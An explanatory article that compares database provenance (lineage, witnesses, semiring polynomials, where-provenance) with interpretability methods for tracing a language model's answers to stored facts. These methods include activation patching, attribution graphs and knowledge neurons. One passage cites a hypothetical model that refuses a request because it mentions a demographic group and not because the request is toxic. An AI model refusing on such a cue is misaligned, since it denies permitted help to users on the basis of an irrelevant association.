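# Tracing a language model's conclusions to the stored facts that support them

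## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In training it learns a vast number of associations, such as "Austin is the capital of Texas", and it can later reproduce many of them without being given a document. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, after the parameters, or weights, that training adjusts. A stored fact is one such association. The term is convenient but could mislead, because nobody has settled whether a fact is a separate unit inside the network, like a row in a database table.

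Models also draw conclusions from what they have stored, and the finished text rarely shows which facts they used. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave a simple case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They typed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" into Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and it answered "Austin". The model could have reached that answer by combining two stored facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. It could also have learned to follow "capital" and "Dallas" with "Austin", without using Texas, because the two cities often appear together in text. Both routes give the same answer, and Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Haiku used both.

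Later models do this more often. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports tests in which models had to combine two or three facts without writing out the steps. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of the two-fact questions and 18% of the three-fact questions correctly. When the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, those scores rose to 60% and 34%. The filler has no information about the subject of the question, so the facts still had to come from the model's weights, and there was no written reasoning to check. In database theory, provenance has exact definitions that specify which records support an answer. Whether similar definitions can apply to a neural network depends on how the network computes.

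### One run of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The division can be awkward: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then updates that vector step by step. The running state at one token position is the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update in a form that simplifies to

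$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}_i^{l} + \text{MLP}_i^{l}$$

where $x_i^l$ is the state at position $i$ after layer $l$. Each layer has two parts, and each part adds its output to the state.

The first part is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head at position $i$ computes a weight for every position up to and including $i$, reads from those positions in proportion to their weights, and adds the result at position $i$. In the Dallas prompt, the model makes its prediction at the last token, "is", so anything it works out at "Dallas" can reach the answer only through attention heads.

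The second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block), works on one position at a time. Its output is a sum over its neurons,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u\, w_u$$

where $n_u$ measures how strongly neuron $u$ responds to the incoming state and $w_u$ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds in proportion. Ferrando and colleagues point to a well-known reading of this formula as a memory: the neuron detects a pattern (say, Texas together with capital) and writes out an associated value (something that favours "Austin"). That reading is one reason researchers went looking for facts in MLP layers. The formula alone does not establish that any real neuron holds a whole fact.

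After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Since each part of the network adds its output to the state, the logit for "Austin" splits (leaving aside a normalisation step) into one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original token vector. These terms are a poor record of where the answer came from, because they cover only what each part adds directly at the last position. If an MLP layer retrieved "Texas" at the position of "Dallas", that output would have no term of its own, even if the answer depended on it.

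A model's weights are the numbers that training fixes, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. Its activations are the values it computes for a particular prompt. Lincroft and colleagues note that a run has only the weights and the prompt text to draw on. The prompt about Dallas never mentions Austin, so the answer must come from the weights, but it can affect the output only through activations. Most tools for studying these models read or change activations, so they can show that an activation mattered, but showing that a stored fact mattered takes a further argument.

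The order of the layers complicates that argument. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* measured how much transformers of different sizes can learn, and its results support the hypothesis that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer two-step questions without written reasoning. A likely explanation is that "Texas" becomes available only partway through the layers, too late for the earlier ones to look up its capital, so the model needs a second copy of the fact in a later layer. If this holds for large models too, "Austin is the capital of Texas" may be stored in two places, and the copy used to answer a direct question may not be the one used to answer the question about Dallas.

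### Activation patching

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal computation. Its basic causal experiment is activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and records the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". In a third run, the experimenter uses the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites one activation with its saved Louvre value. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Researchers usually repeat this across many layers and positions.

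The size of the shift has a name in the theory of causation, the indirect effect. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define it as

$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

Here $m$ is the measured output (such as the logit for "Rome"), $x$ is the prompt, $z$ is the activation under test, and $z_1$ is its natural value. The $do$ means the experimenter forces $z$ to $z_2$.

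What patching can find depends on the choice of prompts. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre picks out the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while swapping the English sentence for an Italian one picks out those that track language. Patching between a prompt about Dallas and one about a city in another state would miss whatever handles the word "capital", because both prompts contain it.

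The result also depends on which run the value is copied into. Denoising puts a value from the normal ("clean") run into a run on an altered ("corrupted") prompt, and tests whether that value is enough to restore the answer. Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run, and tests whether the clean value was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a small imaginary circuit to show that the two tests can give completely different results.

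| How two parts combine | Restoring one part in a corrupted run | Corrupting one part in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both | No effect | The answer breaks |
| Either one is enough | The answer returns | No effect |

The Dallas prompt can involve both rows. The two facts about Texas work jointly, so losing either one breaks that route, but the direct association is an alternative route to the answer. If an experimenter corrupts only the Texas step and the model still says "Austin", this doesn't show that the Texas facts played no part, because the direct association may have been enough by itself. Restoring an activation late in the network can also bring back the answer without showing how many separate facts went into it, because that activation already reflects everything computed before it.

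When an experimenter disables an important attention head, other heads sometimes compensate for part of the lost contribution. In one result that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the other heads made up about 70% of it, which would leave only about 30% of the original effect visible.

### Four questions called attribution

People use the word "attribution" for several kinds of inquiry into a model's output. For the answer "Austin" there are at least four, each with its own family of methods:

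- Which training document taught the model this? Influence functions and other training-data methods estimate how the output would change if a document had counted for less in training.
- Which passage in the prompt did the model use? Context attribution removes passages and measures how the response changes.
- Which stored fact did the model use? Activation patching and attribution graphs look for the internal steps that produced the answer.
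- Which text would support the claim? Citation systems search for a source and check whether the claim follows from it.

Attribution graphs are the newest of these tools. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build one for each prompt. Its nodes are interpretable features, and its edges are estimates of how much each feature contributes to later ones.

These questions are easy to confuse because their methods overlap. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) show that methods for scoring input features, training data and model components rely on much the same techniques. These methods remove or alter something and observe how the output changes, but they differ in what they remove or alter. A survey by Pang, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Model Sourcing*, sorts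 methods by whether they trace an output to a model, its internal structure, its training data or external data. Neither paper has a separate category for stored facts. Model components come closest, but one component, such as an attention head, may take part in recalling thousands of facts.

The prompt question and the stored-fact question can be hard to tell apart in practice, since the same information may be in both the prompt and the model's weights. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a documentation page for pandas, a Python library for handling data. The page correctly states that a certain command works in version 1.x. If the model already has that fact in its weights, removing the page changes nothing, and the page gets a low score. A low score might therefore mean either that the page was irrelevant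 or that the model's weights already contained the information.

To test this, Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned models on one collection of cybersecurity texts and kept another out of training. They then built 1,987 questions whose prompts mixed passages from the two, and checked whether four context-attribution methods could identify which passages carried knowledge already in the weights. The best result was 0.52, where guessing would score 0.5. The methods were at some disadvantage, because they were not designed to sort passages this way and Trinh and colleagues had to add a rule that turned scores into labels. Still, one would expect them to fail, since deleting a sentence from the prompt doesn't change the weights.

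### Cause and support

The last of the four questions differs more fundamentally from the others. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative from contributive attribution, and most later work follows that distinction. Corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports an output because it contains the same words, a valid paraphrase, or something from which the claim follows. This test doesn't depend on the model, so if a different model gave the same answer, the same sources would corroborate it.

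Contributive attribution identifies what produced a model's output. Worledge and colleagues define it for training sources by comparing the model with one trained on the same data minus the source. Their example is a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. In one version of their test, a source contributed if the model trained without it would output only "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if that model would output "3,475,000 metres", which is the same claim in different units.

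*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction between corroborative and contributive methods to passages in a prompt. In one example, a model misreads a sentence in the prompt and states something false. A contributive method should find the misread sentence, while a corroborative method may find nothing, because nothing in the prompt supports the statement.

A stored fact fits neither of the formal definitions from Worledge and colleagues, because it is neither a text that a reader could consult nor a training document that someone could leave out. Asking which stored fact a model used is still a contributive question in the broader sense, because it is about causes. An atlas corroborates "Austin" equally well whether the model went through Texas or took the shortcut, so it cannot show which route the model took. Training documents do not settle the matter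 either. Thousands of pages give the capital of Texas, so leaving out any one of them would probably change nothing, even if the model relies heavily on the fact it learned from them.

### Why an auditor would ask about stored facts

A language model can give a correct answer based on false stored information. For example, a model might still have Lagos stored as the capital of Nigeria, although Abuja replaced it in 1991. If asked whether Nigeria's capital lies south of the Sahara, the model will correctly answer yes, because both cities do. If asked whether the capital is on the coast, it will wrongly answer yes, because Lagos is coastal and Abuja is not. The same can happen with information that was never true. A model that places the European Central Bank in Brussels instead of Frankfurt will still be right that the bank's home city uses the euro. A test that checks only the answers to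 the Sahara and euro questions will not detect either error.

Irrelevant associations are harder to spot, because there may be no false statement to find. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that might refuse a request because it represented the request as toxic, or because the request happened to mention a particular demographic group. The refusal looks the same to the user in both cases, but refusing because of toxicity is much more likely to carry over safely to untested requests.

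Citations do not help much with this question. Worledge and colleagues point out that checking an output against outside sources does little to explain why the model produced it, and leaves few options for correcting the model when the output is wrong. An auditor who could name the stored fact could check it and look for other answers that depend on it. For Haiku and the Dallas prompt, the auditor might need to name two alternatives, the pair of facts about Texas and the direct link from Dallas to Austin. The auditor would need to know about both, because correcting one could leave the other producing the old answer.

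## Why-, how- and where-provenance in databases

A relational database stores facts as rows in tables, and a query is a short program that builds a new table from them. Provenance is an account of how something in the new table depends on the old rows. Buneman and Tan (2018), in *Data Provenance*, trace their interest in the subject to biologists who were building molecular databases during the Human Genome Project. The biologists kept meticulous notes of their queries and manual corrections but still lost track of where their data had come from. They needed a simple explanation of a single number or row, which was hard to extract from the whole history.

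The two routes from Dallas to Austin fit into a database with three records:

| Label | Table and its columns | Record |
|---|---|---|
| $l$ | Located (place, state) | Dallas, Texas |
| $c$ | Capital (state, city) | Texas, Austin |
| $d$ | Direct (place, city) | Dallas, Austin |

Database researchers call each row a tuple. The query looks for the capital that goes with Dallas, and it does so in two ways. It joins Located with Capital, which means that it pairs up rows with the same state, and keeps the city from any pair that starts with Dallas. It also looks up Dallas in Direct. The union of the two results is the answer:

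$$Q = \pi_{\text{city}}(\sigma_{\text{place}=\text{Dallas}}(\text{Located} \bowtie \text{Capital})) \,\cup\, \pi_{\text{city}}(\sigma_{\text{place}=\text{Dallas}}(\text{Direct}))$$

Here $\bowtie$ is the join, $\sigma$ selects rows that meet a condition, and $\pi$ (projection) keeps only the named column. The union merges duplicates, so the output is a single row, "Austin".

### Lineage and witnesses

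Cui, Widom and Wiener proposed the notion of lineage in 2000, for companies that combine data from many sources. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, restate the definition for a single operation, such as a join or a union. The lineage of an output row is a selection of input rows that meets three conditions:

- Applied to the selected rows alone, the operation produces that output row and nothing else.
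- Every selected row contributes. If it stands in for all the selected rows of its table, the operation still produces something.
- No larger selection meets both of these conditions.

To find the lineage of an answer when the query has several operations, one works backwards through them. The union merged an "Austin" from the join with an "Austin" from Direct, and lineage includes both because it has to be as large as possible. The joined row came from $l$ and $c$, and the one from Direct came from $d$, so the lineage of the answer is $\{l, c, d\}$.

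An answer that needed all three records at once would have exactly the same lineage. Glavic (2021), in *Data Provenance*, shows why that matters with a query that lists the names of students and teachers who drink more than one cup of coffee a day. A student and a teacher who both qualify are called Peter. From a flat list of the inputs behind "Peter", one can see that deleting the student might affect the answer, but not whether the name would disappear. (It wouldn't, because of the teacher.)

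Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, introduced a finer notion, why-provenance, which keeps the alternatives apart. It starts from the idea of a witness, a set of records that is enough by itself to produce the answer. If $I$ is the whole database and $t$ is the output row, the witnesses are

$$\text{Wit}(Q, I, t) = \{\, J \subseteq I : t \in Q(J) \,\}$$

$J$ is a witness if the query's output contains $t$ when $J$ is the entire database. Three records have eight subsets, and five of them are witnesses for "Austin": $\{d\}$, $\{l, c\}$, $\{l, d\}$, $\{c, d\}$ and $\{l, c, d\}$. A witness is minimal if removing any record from it stops it from being a witness, so the minimal witnesses are $\{d\}$ and $\{l, c\}$.

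In a large database, nearly all witnesses contain unneeded records. For example, adding any record about Ohio to $\{d\}$ gives another witness for the same answer. Why-provenance is therefore a much smaller collection, the witness basis, which follows from the steps of the query. A stored row starts with one witness, itself. A join combines each witness for one of its rows with each witness for the other, while a union or projection pools the witnesses of the rows it merges. In the example, the join combines $\{l\}$ with $\{c\}$, and the union then adds $\{d\}$, so the why-provenance of "Austin" is $\{\{l, c\}, \{d\}\}$. The minimal witness basis excludes every member that contains another member, and for this query it is the same as the witness basis.

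Choosing a single minimal witness to report can be arbitrary. *Postulates for Provenance* (Bogaerts, Jakubowski and Van den Bussche, 2024) examines which requirements such an explanation can meet together. For example, a method cannot always return a minimal sufficient set and also follow a general rule that always picks the same one. If two records support an answer in exactly the same way, nothing in the data favours either.

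To remove an answer, a deletion has to break every one of its minimal witnesses. Deleting only $d$ leaves "Austin" in place, because it can still be reached through Texas. Deleting $d$ and $l$ removes it, and so does deleting $d$ and $c$, but deleting $c$ has the side effect that every other Texan city in Located loses its route to Austin too. Cheney and colleagues report that for queries that combine joins with projections or unions, deciding whether an answer can be deleted without side effects is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case.

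### Provenance polynomials

Why-provenance lists the sets of records that are each enough to produce a result, but it doesn't show how the query combined them. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) found a way to record this in *Provenance Semirings*, after noticing that several kinds of database did "strikingly similar" calculations. In a table with duplicates, for example, a join multiplies the number of copies of the rows it pairs, and a union adds the number of copies in the two tables. Databases of uncertain facts use "and" for joins and "or" for unions in the same way. Green and colleagues kept the multiplication and addition but applied them to labels for the records instead of numbers.

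The rules are short. Each stored row begins with its own label. A join multiplies the labels of the rows that it pairs, and a union or projection adds the labels of the rows that it merges. A selection multiplies by 1 if the row meets the condition and by 0 if it does not. For "Austin", the join gives $l \cdot c$, Direct gives $d$, and the union gives

$$l \cdot c + d$$

This expression is the how-provenance of the answer. A product means that the query used records jointly, and a sum separates alternative derivations.

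The labels must form a commutative semiring under the two operations. Addition and multiplication must each give the same result in any order and grouping, and adding 0 or multiplying by 1 must change nothing. Multiplication must also distribute over addition, and anything times 0 must be 0. Subtraction is not necessary. Green and colleagues proved that a list of standard query rearrangements, such as changing the order of joins, preserves the labels as well as the answers exactly when these laws hold. Their list omits the familiar rules that the union or join of a table with itself is the same table. Both rules fail when a table can contain duplicates.

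Powers and coefficients carry information too. In an example from Green and colleagues, one answer has the polynomial $2r^2 + rs$ and another has $2s^2 + rs$. The query derives each answer in three ways, and both have the lineage $\{r, s\}$. If $r$ turns out to be wrong, one can set it to 0. The polynomial $2r^2 + rs$ then becomes 0, so that answer has lost all its support, while $2s^2 + rs$ becomes $2s^2$ and keeps two derivations. (Green and colleagues call the flat set of records why-provenance, a name that Cheney and colleagues reserve for sets of witnesses.)

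One polynomial can answer many questions, because the labels can stand for values of different kinds. Tannen (2017), in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, lists uses that include trust, access control and the pricing of data. For $l \cdot c + d$, with some invented values:

| Question about "Austin" | Meaning of + | Meaning of · | Values of $l$, $c$, $d$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
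| How many derivations does it have? | addition | multiplication | 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Does it survive without $d$? | or | and | true, true, false | true |
| How trusted is its best derivation? | maximum | multiplication | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.72 |
| What does its cheapest derivation cost? | minimum | addition | \$6, \$3, \$10 | \$9 |

The Texas route has a trust score of $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, and the direct record has a score of 0.5. The maximum is 0.72, so the most trusted derivation goes through Texas. Green and colleagues proved that evaluating the polynomial afterwards gives the same result as running the query directly on the values, as long as the new operations also form a commutative semiring. Some systems that combine neural networks with logical rules rely on this property.

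If 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 were independent probabilities that the records are true, the probability that at least one route holds would be $1 - (0.28 \times 0.5) = 0.86$. The figure of 0.72 is therefore not the probability that "Austin" is correct. Cheney and colleagues describe Trio, a database system that calculates such probabilities from a stored formula much like the polynomial. When two derivations share a record, Trio can't simply multiply their chances of failure, because that would treat the shared record as two independent ones.

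The other notions can be derived from the polynomial by discarding information. Tannen illustrates this with $2x^2y + xy + 5y^2 + xz$, which describes nine derivations. Dropping the coefficients and exponents gives the why-provenance, $\{\{x, y\}, \{y\}, \{x, z\}\}$. The set $\{x, y\}$ contains $\{y\}$, so the minimal witness basis is $\{\{y\}, \{x, z\}\}$. Pooling all the records in the why-provenance gives the lineage, $\{x, y, z\}$. The polynomial generally cannot be recovered from these simpler forms, since different polynomials such as $d$ and $d^2$ have the same why-provenance.

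### Where a value came from

Buneman, Khanna and Tan also introduced where-provenance, which is about cells instead of whole records. A cell is one column of one row in one table, and the where-provenance of an output value is the set of cells from which the query copied it. The query copied "Austin" from the city cells of $c$ and $d$. It copied nothing from $l$, even though the Texas route fails without $l$. A record can therefore be essential to a derivation even when none of its cells are in the where-provenance. Cheney and colleagues proved that any cell in the where-provenance belongs to a record in the lineage.

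A cell with a matching value is a source only if the query copies from it. If Located also contained the record (Austin, Texas), "Austin" would appear in a third cell, but that cell would not count because the query never copies from the place column.

The polynomial also doesn't determine the where-provenance. For example, if a row of Located has New York as both the place and the state, a query that returns the row unchanged and a query that swaps its two columns produce the same output from it, with the same polynomial, the row's label. But the first query copies the first "New York" from the place column, and the second copies it from the state column. Cheney and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that where-provenance is not a special case of the semiring approach.

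### Rewriting the query

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same answers on every possible database. Database software often rewrites a query into an equivalent one that runs faster, and different programmers write the same request in different ways. These differences can change the provenance of the answers even though the answers stay the same.

| Version of the query | How-provenance | Why-provenance | Minimal witness basis |
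|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $l \cdot c + d$ | $\{\{l, c\}, \{d\}\}$ | $\{\{l, c\}, \{d\}\}$ |
| Direct joined with itself | $l \cdot c + d^2$ | $\{\{l, c\}, \{d\}\}$ | $\{\{l, c\}, \{d\}\}$ |
| Extra branch joining Direct with Located | $l \cdot c + d + l \cdot d$ | $\{\{l, c\}, \{d\}, \{l, d\}\}$ | $\{\{l, c\}, \{d\}\}$ |

Joining Direct with itself on both columns is redundant, since each row matches only itself, but it turns $d$ into $d^2$. This can change which derivation is most trusted. If the score of $c$ were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the Texas route would score 0.36. In the original query, the direct record would be more trusted, at 0.5. After the self-join, the direct record would score only 0.25, so the Texas route would be more trusted.

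The extra branch finds "Austin" by combining $d$ with $l$. It can never add an answer, because $d$ alone is enough, but it adds a witness and a third derivation. It can also change the lineage. If the database did not contain $c$, the lineage of "Austin" would be $\{d\}$ under the original query and $\{l, d\}$ with the extra branch.

Where-provenance can depend on which of two equal columns a query names. Suppose the Texas route returned the state along with the city. The join guarantees that $l$ and $c$ contain the same state, so a programmer can ask for either Located.state or Capital.state and get the same output. The choice determines whether the query copies "Texas" from $l$ or from $c$. DBNotes, a system that attaches comments to individual cells, has a setting that removes this dependence by combining the where-provenance from all equivalent versions of a query. However, the combined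 provenance can include cells that the query actually run did not copy from.

Of the notions of provenance that describe a single query as written, only the minimal witness basis is the same for all equivalent queries. Cheney and colleagues prove this as follows. Whether a set of records is a witness depends only on what the query returns, so equivalent queries have the same witnesses and the same minimal witnesses. Every witness contains a member of the witness basis, and each member of the basis is itself a witness. A minimal witness cannot contain a smaller witness, so it must be a member of the basis. The minimal members of the basis are therefore exactly the minimal witnesses, which are the same for all equivalent queries.

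The proof requires the query to be monotone, meaning that adding records never removes an answer. For a monotone query, someone who can run the query but not read it can still find all the minimal witnesses by running it on subsets of the records. Glavic (2024), in *Provenance Models*, calls this a black-box approach and points out that $n$ records have $2^n$ subsets to try. That is eight runs for the Dallas example and more than a trillion for a database of 40 records. Finding one minimal witness takes far fewer runs, because one can delete the records one at a time and restore any whose loss removes the answer.

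Even unlimited runs would not reveal whether the query used $d$ or $d^2$, or which cell supplied "Texas", because both versions give the same output on every database. Output that included the number of derivations would reveal more, since two copies of $d$ would add 2 to the count under the original query and 4 after the self-join. Establishing how-provenance or where-provenance requires the query itself or some record of how it ran. Buneman and Tan make the related, more general point that the input records do not fully explain an answer unless one also accounts for the query.

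### Eager and lazy provenance

A system can record provenance while the query runs or reconstruct it afterwards. Cheney and colleagues call these the eager and lazy approaches.

An eager system carries the labels along with the data. When the join pairs $l$ with $c$, the system writes $l \cdot c$ next to the new row, so the query returns "Austin" with its polynomial. This takes extra time and storage, but the provenance can remain available even if the source tables later disappear. Tannen puts the overhead at about 30% for ORCHESTRA, a system for sharing data between databases. DBNotes carries where-provenance in the same way, by giving each cell an address and copying it along with the cell's value.

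A lazy system stores nothing extra and builds a reverse query only when someone asks about an answer. For "Austin", the reverse query repeats the join, keeps only the rows with both Dallas and Austin, and splits them back into their parts, $l$ and $c$. A similar search of Direct gives $d$. WHIPS, the data warehouse system for which Cui and colleagues developed lineage, largely worked this way. The lazy approach needs no changes to the software that runs the query, but the source data must still be available.

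Reconstruction can also produce derivations that never took place. SPIDER is a lazy tool for debugging the rules that move data from one database to another. Suppose one rule copies (Dallas, Austin) from Direct into a new table, and another reads the Dallas row in Located and requires the new table to list some capital for Dallas, without specifying which. SPIDER would trace the finished row (Dallas, Austin) to both $d$ and $l$, because the row satisfies both rules. But the rule for Located would have left the capital blank, so it could not have supplied "Austin". Cheney and colleagues discuss a case with this structure and call the extra derivation arguably "spurious". ORCHESTRA, which records derivations as they happen, would report only the copy from Direct.

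### What the definitions assume

All of these results are for queries in positive relational algebra, which can select, project, join, merge and rename but cannot test for the absence of a record. Negation breaks monotonicity, so adding a record can remove an answer. For example, a query might return Nigeria's capital unless a table of former capitals contains it. With only the outdated record (Nigeria, Lagos), the query returns "Lagos". Adding Lagos to the table of former capitals removes that answer, so the outdated record is a witness but the larger set containing it is not. Bogaerts and colleagues handle this by letting an explanation include absent facts. In this example, "Lagos" is in the answer because one table lists it and the other does not. Tannen wrote in 2017 that it was still unclear how to track negative information, and there are now several competing proposals.

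Aggregates, such as totals and averages, cause a different problem. In an example from Cheney and colleagues, a query looks for destinations where the average price of a boat tour is above \$250. It returns \$300 for Monterey, the average of one tour at \$400 and another at \$200. Both records contributed, but no cell contains 300, so the query could not have copied the value from anywhere. Deleting the \$200 tour would change the answer to \$400, while deleting the \$400 tour would remove Monterey from the results, because its average would fall to \$200.

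Recursion, where a query can apply a rule to its own results, is also difficult. Bourgaux, Bourhis and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog*, call the semiring definition "uncontroversial" for queries made up of joins and unions, but not for Datalog, a query language with recursion. Suppose a rule derives "Oklahoma borders Texas" from "Texas borders Oklahoma", and vice versa. A derivation can go back and forth between the two facts any number of times, so each fact has infinitely many derivations and its polynomial becomes an infinite sum. The minimal witnesses are still finite, because longer derivations add no new records.

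The definitions of how-provenance and where-provenance also assume that the query is known, which is rarely a problem in a database because somebody wrote the query.

Finally, the definitions assume that the data is already divided into records. Each record has an identity before the query runs, so $l$ refers to the same row in every derivation, and an experimenter can delete that row without changing $c$. Where-provenance also requires each record to have separate cells. A database's designer makes these divisions when setting up the tables. Nobody divides a language model's weights this way, so researchers would have to establish whether training produces anything that corresponds to $l$, $c$ or $d$.

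## What could count as a stored fact in a network

A stored fact would count as a record only if an experimenter could remove it from a model's weights without disturbing other facts. Researchers have proposed candidates ranging from single neurons to patterns spread over a whole weight matrix.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) makes the best-known case for treating an MLP layer as a memory. In its terms, each neuron has a key, which is the vector that determines its response, and a value, which is the fixed vector it adds. The response depends on the dot product of the key and the incoming state, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. If keys matched questions such as "capital of Texas" and values supplied answers such as "Austin", each neuron would be a row in a two-column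 table.

To see what real keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They collected the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the passages often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they often shared a subject, such as television shows. These patterns are much broader than a fact about one state.

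The values were harder to match to the keys. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary, then checked whether its top token was the word that came next in the passage that most activated the key. In the upper layers, the two agreed for up to 3.5% of neurons. This is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but it means most neurons can't be read as pairing a passage with its next word. Agreement was close to zero in the lower layers, possibly because those layers represent words differently from the output.

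A layer also adds up many values. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. When a neuron's top prediction did match the layer's, the word was usually a common one such as "the" or "of". A layer's output is therefore mostly a blend, and it would usually be wrong to trace it to one neuron.

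Later work still describes parts of the network as memories, but does not treat each neuron as a separate record. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these memories with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are add-on networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. However, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), warns that one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, because networks represent more features than they have neurons.

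### Knowledge neurons

A small group of neurons might hold a fact even if one neuron does not. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such groups in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks. Given "The capital of Ireland is __", they scored each MLP neuron by

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

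where $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(\alpha\bar{w})$ is the probability of "Dublin" when the experimenter scales that activation by $\alpha$. The integral adds up the changes in probability as the neuron goes from off to normal. Because nothing else varies, the total is simply the probability that the model loses when the neuron is off.

Some high-scoring neurons might respond to grammar or to a particular word in the prompt. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues tried several wordings of each fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. The number is small partly because they adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average fell between two and five.

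These neurons affected recall. Setting their activations to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. The neurons were also fairly specific. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared 0.09. The neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to a sentence stating that Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland, and much more weakly to one praising Dublin as a destination.

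However, deleting a record that an answer depends on should remove the answer, and a 29% cut would only lower a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43. Giving each of the 27,738 facts in the dataset four neurons of its own would also take about 111,000 neurons, and this version of BERT has 36,864. Many facts must therefore share neurons, so a test of a proposed group has to check what else it affects. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) does this for models that process images as well as text. An earlier method did the least damage to other knowledge but was also less effective at suppressing the target, which suggests that the neurons it selected had little to do with any particular fact.

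Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, object that the method of Dai and colleagues works equally well on things that are not facts. They applied it to the grammar of phrases such as "this student" and "these students". In BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", in the same layers as the neurons for facts. Switching off the plural neuron made BERT less likely to produce "several" and "both", as expected. It had the same effect on "scattered", which can precede a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often precedes a plural. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold patterns of which words go together, and that these patterns do not count as knowledge.

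A network could have neurons for both plurals and facts, but a more serious problem for the theory is that these neurons rarely determine the model's output. Switching them off reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's grammatical choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Redundancy could explain some of these failures, just as "Austin" remains in place after $d$ is deleted from the Dallas database. If so, the neurons are at most one of several supports for the answer.

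### Facts that share every weight

A fact doesn't need any neurons of its own. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, study how one matrix can hold many facts at once. Suppose that every input $x$, such as "capital of Texas", has a random vector $e_x$ of length 1, and every possible answer $y$ has a random vector $u_y$. To store the fact that $x$ has the answer $f(x)$, one multiplies the two vectors into a grid of numbers the size of the whole matrix, called an outer product. The memory is the sum of these grids:

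$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top$$

Multiplying the matrix by $e_x$ looks up the answer:

$$W e_x = u_{f(x)} + \sum_{x' \neq x} (e_{x'} \cdot e_x)\, u_{f(x')}$$

The first term is the answer, and the rest is interference from all the other facts. The interference stays small because random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With 1,024 dimensions, the dot product of two such vectors is typically about 0.03. If a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns held 10,000 facts, the right answer would score about 1, and wrong answers would typically score within about 0.1 of zero. If the vectors had to be exactly perpendicular, the same matrix could hold only 1,024 facts. Nichani and colleagues prove that capacity can grow almost in proportion to the number of weights, both for a single matrix and for an MLP.

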